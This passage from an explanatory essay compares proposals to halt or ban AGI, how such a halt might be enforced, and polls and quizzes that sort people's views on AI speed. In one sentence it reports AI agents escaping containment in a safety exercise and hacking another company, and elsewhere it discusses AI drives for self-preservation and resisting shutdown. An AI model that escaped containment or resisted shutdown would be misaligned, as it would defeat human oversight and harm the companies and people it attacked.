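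His rules for AGI are less absolute. Developers would need a regulator's approval before training began, and they would be liable for any harm their AGI caused, even if they hadn't been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre expects companies to respond by not building AGI until they can make it safe and controllable. His "closed gate" is therefore a condition, though a very demanding one. He also leaves open going further one day, after a global discussion and with strong safety guarantees.

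Aguirre would still build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable but narrow, while a general assistant can answer questions without acting on its own. He concedes that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. This difficulty has already arisen in practice. In September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that over a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company.

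In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre admits that cures would come later without AGI. He argues that people can wait, because almost everyone would still benefit if AGI came later, whereas rushing might lose everything. Almost everyone would still benefit after a short wait, but at the current rate of 60 million deaths a year, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 30-year wait, before AGI could help them.

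Two protest groups with similar names disagree about when, if ever, a halt should end. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A few months later, PauseAI (2025) described its aim as a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems. The pause might still be permanent, because PauseAI (2024) accepts that alignment may be unsolvable and says that nobody should ever train such systems if it is.

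Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI from the start, and wants governments to destroy existing general-purpose models. Its members have barricaded the entrances of AI companies. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach to that of radical climate groups in Britain. Its name can cause confusion with Pause AI. After an attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that both groups had condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member.

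The proposals also set very different limits on training.

| Proposal | Most operations allowed in training | What could end or relax the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | An international decision that higher limits are safe |
| PauseAI (2024) | 10²⁵, unless safety is guaranteed | Knowing how to build safe AI, under democratic control |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | A record of success in alignment, expert agreement and strong controls |
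| Stop AI | 10²⁵ at once, later 10¹² | Nothing |

Aguirre would allow a thousand times as much computation as Scher and colleagues, so a company could obey his rules and still train models far larger than their treaty permits. Stop AI's final limit, 10¹² operations, is far lower. One H100 chip can perform that many in about a thousandth of a second, so the limit would rule out almost every useful neural network, including those that read medical scans. The limit may be a mistake, because the group says it wants to leave room for specialised tools, and it compares the limit, which is on total computation, with the speed of an IBM computer from 2011.

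### Objections that would apply even to safe AI

If researchers proved that a superintelligence would always do what its owners asked, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reason for a ban, but other halt advocates would still have some of their reasons.

Some critics also worry about who would own superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence if a private company built it. A signer of the 2025 Statement complains in *The perpetual technological cage* that, without global agreement on its development, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. The Statement's requirement of public support partly answers this, since voters could reject a safe system whose profits went to a few companies. New forms of ownership or international control might also satisfy these critics, so their objection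 supports "not yet" better than "never".

Aguirre has a more lasting objection. He imagines a chief executive with an AGI adviser whose advice is always good. Rivals have similar advisers, so checking each decision means falling behind, and eventually the executive only clicks "yes, go ahead". People no longer run the company, even though nobody has seized power. He compares a human in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's rules required it to do what the fern wanted, the two would differ too much in speed and complexity for control to mean anything.

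Better safety research could make this problem worse, because people defer most readily to advisers they trust. A person who objects to losing control in this way may never accept superintelligence. People already rely on doctors and pilots whose decisions they can't check, but they can sue or replace those professionals, and other humans can learn the same job.

Protecting work is a weaker reason to draw the line at AGI. Stop AI warns that people who enjoy their jobs would lose their sense of purpose, and that a government cheque would not restore it. But Aguirre expects huge numbers of people to lose their jobs over a period of years even if governments allow only Tool AI. Someone who wants above all to protect jobs would therefore have to restrict much of the AI that Aguirre would permit. Stop AI partly does this by proposing that members of each profession vote on which tools to ban.

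Rosa, the invented cancer doctor, could object that Owen's wish to be useful is a poor reason to let her patients die. Owen might answer that better tools will cure most cancers anyway. His answer depends on how much specialised AI can do alone, and Barnett expects it can do little.

Stop AI also argues for "never" on safety grounds. It says that no experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever, so nobody should build one. The same is true of every technology, and people accept small risks from many of them. The group can reply that nobody can recover from extinction. That justifies a much stricter standard than for aircraft or medicines, but it doesn't justify requiring certainty, which would rule out superintelligence over a one-in-a-billion risk even if it prevented much larger risks from pandemics and war.

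### Whether "until safe" and "never" call for the same actions today

Some campaigners think the difference between these two positions doesn't matter yet. Nobody can show today that superintelligence would be safe, so both groups want a stop, and both can support a treaty, inspections of data centres and an end to the race between companies. A law can't guarantee "never" either, because a later parliament can repeal any ban. On this view, arguing now about what to do in 2060 only divides people who need to work together.

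This is largely right about a simple vote to stop. Ingrid and Owen would both vote yes, as would members of PauseAI and Stop AI. But politicians rarely offer a vote that simple. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that combined the two positions. It would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. Ingrid would welcome the pause but might oppose the permanent ban.

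The bill's definition of superintelligence makes her choice harder. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that AGI. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. Taken literally, this definition might therefore extend the permanent ban to Astra. The full text was not yet public, so the final wording could be narrower.

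Ingrid and Owen would also disagree about funding alignment research. Ingrid needs the research because her condition may never be met without it. Owen could see it as a waste, or as an excuse for companies to carry on. Stop AI calls AI safety "an illusion" and wants a new federal agency whose members must all believe that controlling AGI is impossible. Such an agency could hardly judge fairly whether Ingrid's condition had been met.

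Ingrid and Owen would also disagree about what a treaty should include. Ingrid would want a clear test for ending the halt and a process for applying it. Scher and colleagues only suggest conditions that leaders might adopt, and Owen would want the treaty to include none of them. He might also want inspectors to destroy the most capable models, whereas Ingrid could want to keep some in secure buildings for safety researchers. They could also disagree about Yudkowsky and Soares's hope of producing much more intelligent people who can then build superintelligence safely. Owen would have reason to oppose the whole plan.

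Eventualists and halt advocates disagree most sharply over which outcome is second best. An eventualist might accept Bostrom's argument about the size of the future and think that never building superintelligence would waste nearly all of it. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 20% if companies build superintelligence now and 5% if a ban makes them wait until it is safer. Building now gives an 80% chance of a great future. Waiting gives 95%, multiplied by the chance that the ban ever ends. If she thinks the ban has more than about a 16% chance of becoming permanent (1 − 0.80/0.95), she should prefer to build now. Owen, by contrast, would be delighted if the ban became permanent.

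This matters most if a treaty starts to fail. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against that of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Ingrid might then reluctantly support a careful project at home, while Owen would want the government to keep trying to stop the rival.

### Whether governments could enforce a halt

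All halt advocates face the objection that someone would cheat. Scher and colleagues agree that a partial halt would achieve little. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that an agreement between only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years.

They think a global halt is enforceable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as precedents for inspection. Those treaties have a mixed record, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons programme after the biological weapons ban took effect in 1975. A big data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory, but an AI treaty would also need a better record, since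 a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

Better training methods are a more serious problem than hidden data centers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten years, which one H100 chip could perform in about five hours. Inspectors can't watch every chip, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They regret this and try to keep the ban narrow.

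Scher and colleagues expect such a ban to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and inspectors could interview them. That is less reassuring now that AI agents do much of the research at OpenAI. Scher and colleagues also warn that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. This would require far more intrusive inspections, which is the best argument for starting any halt early.

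Critics also fear that inspections would lead to a police state. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. This may convince someone who expects superintelligence within five years, but it is probably less convincing to someone who expects it in fifty, because the surveillance would begin at once while the greater threat was still decades away.

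A halt could also leave a compute overhang and lead to the sudden jump in ability that Altman feared. If the world's supply of AI chips grew by 30% a year, it would be about 190 times as large after 20 years. Governments could destroy the chips and close the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, but people would lose the AI services they use now. In their draft treaty, they instead keep the chips running under inspection and accept that a country that broke the treaty could move faster.

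If the halt ended by agreement, governments could raise the limit on training gradually, so most of the extra chips would do no harm. The jump is mainly a danger if the treaty collapses. Whether a halt is worth that danger depends on how much researchers can learn about safety without building stronger models. Someone who thinks they need the newest models will see a long halt as mostly lost time.

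A permanent ban also has to survive much longer than a temporary one. If a ban had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 5% chance of lasting 300. An eventualist might need the ban to last only 50 years. Owen could answer that 300 more years of human control would be worth having even if the ban then failed, and that people who grew up with the ban might find it as natural as the bans on cloning humans.

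## How people are placed on a map: surveys, polls, quizzes and guesses

Some map-makers place people by asking them to pick one answer from a short list. Others let people vote on many policies separately, calculate a position from a quiz, or guess from public statements. These methods don't all measure the same thing, so the same person can look like a halt advocate under one and a supporter of ordinary regulation under another.

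### Field's survey of AI experts

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 answers, a response rate of about 10%. To qualify, people needed either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning job or one paper in a peer-reviewed journal or conference proceedings. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

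Field asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" AGI here meant AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research. There were four possible answers:

- Never build it
- Build it "eventually, but not soon"
- Build it "soon, but not as fast as possible"
- Make AI systems more powerful and more general "as fast as possible"

The safety researchers mostly chose "Eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, "with 36 preferring rapid development". Field found little agreement within or between the professions.

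The "36" has no unit, but it is probably a percentage. It can't be a number of people, because industry made up only 16.3% of respondents, which would be about 18 people even if all 111 had stated a profession. Academics made up 66.3%, safety researchers 9.3% and others 8.1%. The four percentages don't match whole numbers of people out of 111, but they do match a total of 86, with 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The "36" would then be 36% of the people in industry, or five of the 14.

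Five people are enough to show that some engineers and researchers in industry want rapid development, but not to show how common the view is. Even if the 14 were a random sample of the industry, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

Comparing the professions is just as hard. Even if all five people who wanted rapid development had come from industry, and none from the eight safety researchers, that split would occur by chance about 8% of the time if profession made no difference. Most of the safety researchers also came from the same fellowship, so they may have shared teachers and reading lists. The 57 academics are a more useful group, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but Field warns that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

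The four answers also fit the four labels badly. Owen, the invented carpenter, would choose "never", and Rosa, the cancer doctor, would choose "as fast as possible". Viktor, the defence official, would probably give the same answer as Rosa, because he can't add that he would stop if rival countries did. No answer allows the speed to depend on conditions, so the survey can't count variabilists. There is no answer for stopping now either, so Ingrid, who wants a halt until AGI is safe, would have to choose "Eventually, but not soon", along with people who oppose any halt and would like AGI to arrive around 2050.

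"Soon" is also vague. An expert who expects AGI in 2060 and wants it in 2045 might answer "Eventually, but not soon". Another who expects it in 2028 and wants it in 2033 might answer "Soon, but not as fast as possible". By the definitions used here, the first is an accelerationist, because they want AGI earlier than they expect it, and the second is not, because they want it later. Field could have told the two apart by also asking when they expected AGI.

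### Two polls with 21 steps

A longer list of options can include conditional policies. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, posted on LessWrong, lists 21 policies in rough order from fastest to slowest. The first is to subsidise superintelligence everywhere and regulate nothing, and the seventh is neutral, with neither subsidies nor regulation. Later policies include making AI companies legally liable for harm, banning AI agents and pausing now, and the last is never to build AGI. Three are pauses that would each begin only after a particular event: AI greatly speeding up AI research, a disaster comparable to Chernobyl, or unemployment above about 20%.

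About 30 people voted, agreeing or disagreeing with each policy separately. A worldwide pause starting now had the strongest support. Voters also strongly supported making progress very slow, pausing after a disaster, and pausing if AI greatly sped up AI research. They gave moderate support to shutting AI down for decades and almost none to a pause by one country alone. They strongly opposed never building AGI.

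LessWrong subtracts votes against from votes for, so a score near zero could come from an even split. The low score for a pause by one country therefore doesn't show that most voters were against it.

A poll of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, used the same 21 steps but asked each voter to mark a single point on the scale. The results from 39 votes were:

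| Position on the scale | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safer American laboratory | 5% |

The two results are compatible, although "never" may seem more popular among the effective altruists than on LessWrong. Five of the 39 effective altruists who voted (13%) chose "never". If the other 34 had been able to vote against it, as LessWrong's voters could, the effective altruists would have appeared strongly opposed to it too.

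Voting on each policy separately also showed that the steps don't form a single scale. If they did, support would rise towards the most popular step and fall steadily after it. On LessWrong, support was strong for very slow progress (step 16), near zero for a pause triggered by unemployment (17), highest for a global pause now (18), near zero for a pause by one country (19), and moderate for a shutdown lasting decades (20). The voters evidently cared about why a pause would begin, who else would join, and how much it would slow AI down.

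Marking a single point hides such differences. Someone who wants to subsidise a safer laboratory now (step 6) but pause after a major disaster (step 14) might mark the average, step 10. That step means pausing if AI greatly speeds up AI research, and this person may not want that. The middle of the scale is also slower than neutral, because only six steps are faster than neutral and 14 are slower. A voter who marked the exact middle to seem moderate would be supporting a ban on training AI above a certain size.

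One effective altruist chose "neutral" and found that no earlier voter was more favourable to acceleration. The voter explained that this position was temporary. Existing AI seemed to them no more dangerous than smartphones, but once AI agents had improved a lot, they would want companies to be liable for harm and AIs to have economic rights, such as owning property. The voter's policy on speed depended on the stage of development, but on the scale it looked like indifference.

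### What the public says about speed

Polls of the public reach far more people, but they usually ask about AI in general. In September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people from a panel recruited by random sampling, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans.

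The 8% are probably an upper limit on the number of committed accelerationists, since some of them may only want better chatbots. The 64% are harder to sort because they could include variabilists, eventualists and halt advocates, as well as people who have never thought about AGI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Someone with that worry might well say that AI is moving too fast, but would gain little from MIRI's draft treaty, which halts the most powerful general AI but allows self-driving vehicles.

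Other pollsters have asked about speed in different ways. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) includes a "not sure" answer. In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

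| Pollster | Choice | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% | 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The same, plus "not sure" | 63% | 2% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | About 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
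| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The last two rows show the largest effect. Against no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, and it won by 46 points. Against mandatory standards, only 21% chose the same ban, and it lost by 45 points. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% of voters preferred the ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite the result that favors their side.

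In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, though only 21% preferred the similar-sounding ban to standards. Voters had to reject standards to choose the ban, but they could agree with the statement without giving up another option. Some may also have expected the standards to keep companies from building uncontrollable AI, since they would require safeguards against AI escaping human control. The AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels, so its exact percentages are less reliable than those from a random sample, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 42 points between two answers from the same survey.

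Adding "not sure" had a smaller effect. Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share saying "too fast", but 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, and its combined share for "about right" and "too slow" was 14 points lower than AP-NORC's. Some people who choose a milder answer may have no opinion, though the polls were seven months apart.

Results can also change within weeks. In early May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. Around the end of the month, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so in answer to a similar question. The Republican figure was 12 points higher than AP-NORC's in September. Between the two polls, President Trump publicly rejected a slowdown, which may have changed some Republicans' minds. But the polls were by different pollsters, so their methods could also explain the gap.

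Summaries of polls can change the wording again. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from an American advocacy group, has the heading "80% of Voters Say Go Slow on AI Development". In the Fox News poll it cites, eight in ten voters favoured a "careful" approach. An accelerationist who thinks companies can be both quick and careful might have given that answer too.

These differences predate the recent calls for a slowdown. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a 2023 survey in which 30% of Americans thought the pace of AI development was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain, leaving just under half who thought it was too fast. In another poll, 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. When the pollsters gave more detail, support for speeding up rose to 15%, while support for slowing down stayed at 72%.

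### Polls about superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey that asked 2,000 American adults separately about more advanced systems. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI would work independently and match skilled human experts at many tasks, including original scientific research. Superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

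In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% of respondents said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 40% wanted developers to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said "never" and 34% wanted to wait for such proof, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

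Unlike Field's scale, this one separates Owen's "never" from Ingrid's "not until it is safe". "Never" was 13 points more popular for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, so the result of a poll that didn't define "AGI" could depend on which kind people imagined.

People gave less consistent answers when they rated several approaches separately. About 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, so at least 37% supported both (73 + 64 − 100). Some of them may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, which would be consistent.

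People who worked in AI or machine learning gave answers that are harder to reconcile. They supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach, but 52% also supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. A report that used only one of these questions could describe the group as cautious or as accelerationist, depending on which it used.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on this issue and released the results alongside its call to prohibit superintelligence. The description of superhuman AI mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but it told respondents that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks, which may have made some people more cautious. The report also lists ratings of dangers such as extinction before the question about development. If respondents saw them in that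 order, the dangers would have been fresh in their minds. The results are good evidence of what people think after a short briefing, but weaker evidence of what they thought before it.

### Guesses about other people

Public figures rarely answer these surveys, so maps of named people often rely on guesses. Bensinger and Trazzi's chart plotted when people expected AGI and how safe they thought it would be. In 2022 someone made an interactive version, where people could log in with Twitter and add themselves. The site's creator also added others, using their public predictions where possible, or a rough guess if they seemed to have said enough to support one.

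A reader questioned the date given for Paul, apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and mentioned Ajeya Cotra's median forecast of 2040. The reader didn't know what date to give Demis Hassabis, and suggested leaving out people without data or at least marking the guesses. The author promised to correct Paul's position, agreed that the chart should make guesses clearer, and offered to add labels in a couple of months if enough people were interested. Until then, visitors couldn't tell guesses from positions people had entered themselves.

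Readers can correct a wrong guess only if they notice it and know the person's actual position. This is more likely when the person has written a lot about their forecasts than when they have said little. Even an accurate position can become outdated. A dot placed for Yudkowsky in 1998, for example, would have been out of date by 2023. A date and a link to a statement beside each dot would let readers check it.

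Guessing how fast someone wants AI is harder than guessing when they expect it, because experts publish many more forecasts than preferences. A person's employer can be a misleading clue. About two-thirds or more of the effective altruists who voted on personal choices thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those accepted work on making AI more capable. But in a separate vote on policy, 39% wanted AI paused now or AGI never built. Some people may have voted on only one of these questions, but plenty of people evidently don't think working for an AI company means wanting AI sooner.

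People can also misjudge their opponents. The LessWrong poll was a response to critics at both ends of the debate, who placed rationalists, the community around that site, at the opposite end from themselves. Some thought rationalists wanted to accelerate AI so that they could live forever, and others thought they wanted no AGI at all. The votes contradicted both views, although the 30 people who chose to vote may not represent the whole community.

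### Quizzes that assign a type

Quizzes let people place themselves without having to know what the labels mean. The AI Compass, by someone called bambamramfan, began to attract attention in June 2026. Willison took the version with 29 questions and 30 types. Its chart runs from "overhyped" on the left to "transformative" on the right, and from "bad" at the bottom to "good" at the top.

A person's type seems to depend only on two scores, "impact", or how transformative AI seems, and "valence", or how good it seems. Each type has its own region of the chart. *graham-pilled toward ai* describes version 11, which has only 15 questions, and reports scores of +4.3 for impact and +4.9 for valence, in the region of "The Venture Capitalist". Boing Boing's *The AI compass tells you what flavor Basilisk food you are* reports a result on the border between "The Skeptic" and "The Shrug". If type depends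 only on the two scores, people who disagree on many questions can get the same type when their totals are similar, and someone near a border could get a different one by changing a single answer.

Neither score measures how fast a person wants AI built. *I wouldn't call myself a 'true believer'* is by someone who was given that label despite wanting better regulation of AI and worrying about surveillance. The same person thinks AI is useful and more consequential than blockchain, which would probably raise both scores. Similarly, an accelerationist and an eventualist who both expect AGI to be wonderful could end up side by side.

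Each type also has a "patron saint", a real person meant to represent it. These matches are also guesses, unless all 30 people took the quiz. *Use the AI compass to chart your AI archetype* (2026) names Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, as the patron saint of "The True Believer". Simon Willison's own answers made him "The Garage Tinkerer", the type he was chosen to represent, so at least one guess was right. One reader doubted the match for the writer Matt Yglesias, saying he expected AI to change the world much more than his type suggests. Another reader asked whether the quiz's author had tested it on a large group or only imagined how each type would answer.

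A quiz's answer options can also put people in the wrong place on the map. One person who took the AI Compass quiz thought that AI might be conscious and that this wouldn't necessarily change how people should treat it, but found no answer that combined the two views. Another complained that most questions offered only a range from good to bad, with no room for indifference or resignation. FlowingData suspected that the quiz's author had used AI to make both the questions and the types it sorts people into. The quiz is an entertaining way to start a conversation, but a count of its results would be poor evidence of what people want.

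Two other quizzes have no axis for speed. *ai compass tests* describes the AI Future Compass, which has 20 questions and had almost 600 responses. Its axes are how dangerous AI is and whether human institutions will handle it safely. This separates the view that AI is harmless from the view that governments will cope with its dangers, which could be confused on the 2022 chart. *AI Safety Compass* has 40 questions about how much priority AI safety research should have and whether AI should be open to everyone or restricted.

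*Survey*, a pilot survey posted on LessWrong, places people on six scales, including one on whether AI could ever be conscious. Anyone turning those six positions into four labels would still have to decide which scales matter most.

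## The beliefs behind a position on speed

A person's preferred speed might depend on both what they expect AI to do and what they value. Someone who expects AI to resist shutdown has much more reason to want a halt than someone who thinks of it as a tool with an off switch. But people who expect the same future may still want different things, because they disagree about whose lives count or whether humans should stay in charge. Better forecasts alone may therefore not settle the argument over speed.

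### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Besides asking experts when people should build AGI, Field asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

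Experts who saw AI as a tool generally wanted AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon only leaned towards agreeing with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" (an average of 3.4, where 3 is neutral), while those who never wanted it disagreed fairly firmly (1.8).

The two views are tendencies, and many experts mixed them. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both (43 + 77 − 100). People in industry were more inclined than academics to see future AIs as mere tools, but slightly less confident about turning them off.

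The gap between 3.4 and 1.8 doesn't show that beliefs about the off switch affect how soon people want AGI. Being excited about AGI may instead make it easier to believe that someone can always turn it off. Profession could also explain the gap. The safety researchers averaged only 1.3 on the off-switch statement, and most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". Their training and colleagues might have encouraged both answers. The sample was also small, and if only five people answered "never", their average could easily be off by a point.

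Field suspects that some experts dismiss the risk because they haven't read about it. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AIs more capable than themselves, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about ways to supervise it. Some of the links between familiarity and belief were also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all try to stay switched on, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23²).

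An experiment within the survey could have provided better evidence. The experts rated the statements before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Because the choice was random, a clear difference between the groups would have shown that the warnings changed people's minds. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out coincidence. Because the texts hardly changed the experts' beliefs, the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of beliefs on preferred timing.

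### Maps that sort people by what they expect

Two of the three doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe also differ over control. Believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree that superintelligence could come within years and would be powerful enough to defeat any army, but they disagree about whether its makers could control it. Believers in the replacement doctrine don't expect AI to become that powerful.

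Amadori and colleagues placed experts by reading their essays, interviews and posts. Some were easy to place. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went under dominance, Yudkowsky under extinction and LeCun under replacement. Amodei appears under all three. He has argued that democracies could turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable advantage, and he signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He has also described a future in which AI does most jobs without overturning the economic order.

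People who share a doctrine can prefer different speeds. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the race and then offer China a deal, but someone who also expects dominance could want the deal before anyone wins. Yudkowsky wants a halt, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement about extinction and kept building. Among people who hold the replacement doctrine, some look forward to faster science, while others fear mass unemployment and might prefer slower change.

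A review from the American research organisation RAND sorts people by their forecasts instead. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe three types:

- Scaling maximalists expect today's methods, with more computing power and help from AI researchers, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.
- Paradigm shift advocates think AGI also needs new ideas. Some expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, and others in the 2050s or later.
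- Economic skeptics may accept an early date for AGI, but they expect regulation, slow-moving organisations and a shortage of robots to delay its effects on the economy until the 2040s or later.

The third type concerns a different question from the other two, so one person could be both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic. Sarma and colleagues drew these ideal types from published forecasts and arguments, and they think few people match one exactly. They give Amodei as an example of a scaling maximalist, and LeCun and the AI critic Gary Marcus as examples of paradigm shift advocates.

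They also call *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and others, the most detailed account of the scaling maximalist view. Amodei and Kokotajlo therefore belong to the same type, although Amodei runs a company that builds frontier AI and Kokotajlo wants governments to cap AI capabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still reach different conclusions, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

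Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use only two camps. Transformationalists believe that AGI is coming and will transform society, and skeptics doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak version:

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Altman) | It is likely but not certain (Bostrom) |
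| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | Long-term forecasts are possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong models (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

Fisher and Severini placed these people by reading their work. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will keep accelerating. Kurzweil, for example, thinks progress as a whole grows exponentially, while Modis thinks it follows an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. It is hard to tell where such a curve will flatten. Modis himself expected in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

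Fisher and Severini deliberately leave out whether AGI would be good or bad, so their transformationalists include both people who want it and people who fear it. The strong version leaves little reason to want a halt, and Fisher and Severini warn that belief in inevitability could be self-fulfilling. If enough powerful companies and countries believe that someone will build AGI, each will hurry to be first, even if all of them would have preferred to wait.

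### Short timelines to AGI, long ones to superintelligence

People who agree on when AGI will arrive may still disagree about what happens next. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra recalls that ten years ago people argued about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Now even many people who doubt the risk of extinction expect AGI within about ten years, and Cotra suspects their doubts have shifted to how soon it will transform the physical world.

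Some people expect AGI to be just the next invention that keeps rich economies growing at 2% a year. Others expect something like the arrival of an advanced alien species within a few years. Both groups can say "AGI by 2030", so a map with an axis for when AGI arrives would put them side by side.

Cotra argues that this one difference explains many disagreements about policy. If AI doubles the old pace of technological progress, a country with a six-month lead over another is ahead by one year of progress at the old pace. If AI makes progress 400 times faster, the same lead amounts to 200 years, which could be like having missiles against muskets. Losing the race would be unpleasant but tolerable in the first case, but it could mean losing everything in the second.

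The argument for slowing down also depends on takeoff speed. If takeoff is fast, Cotra would welcome a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before dealing with the technology of 2200. Someone who expects progress to speed up only slightly would see little need for extra time.

This explains why a worrier and a doubter who expect AGI at the same date want different policies. It doesn't explain why people who expect an enormous transformation disagree with each other. Yudkowsky and the founders of e/acc all think superintelligence could remake the world, but he wants it stopped and they want it sooner. Someone who expects no takeoff might also be content with the present pace, since they would see less to gain from hurrying and less to fear.

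### Breaking the argument into its parts

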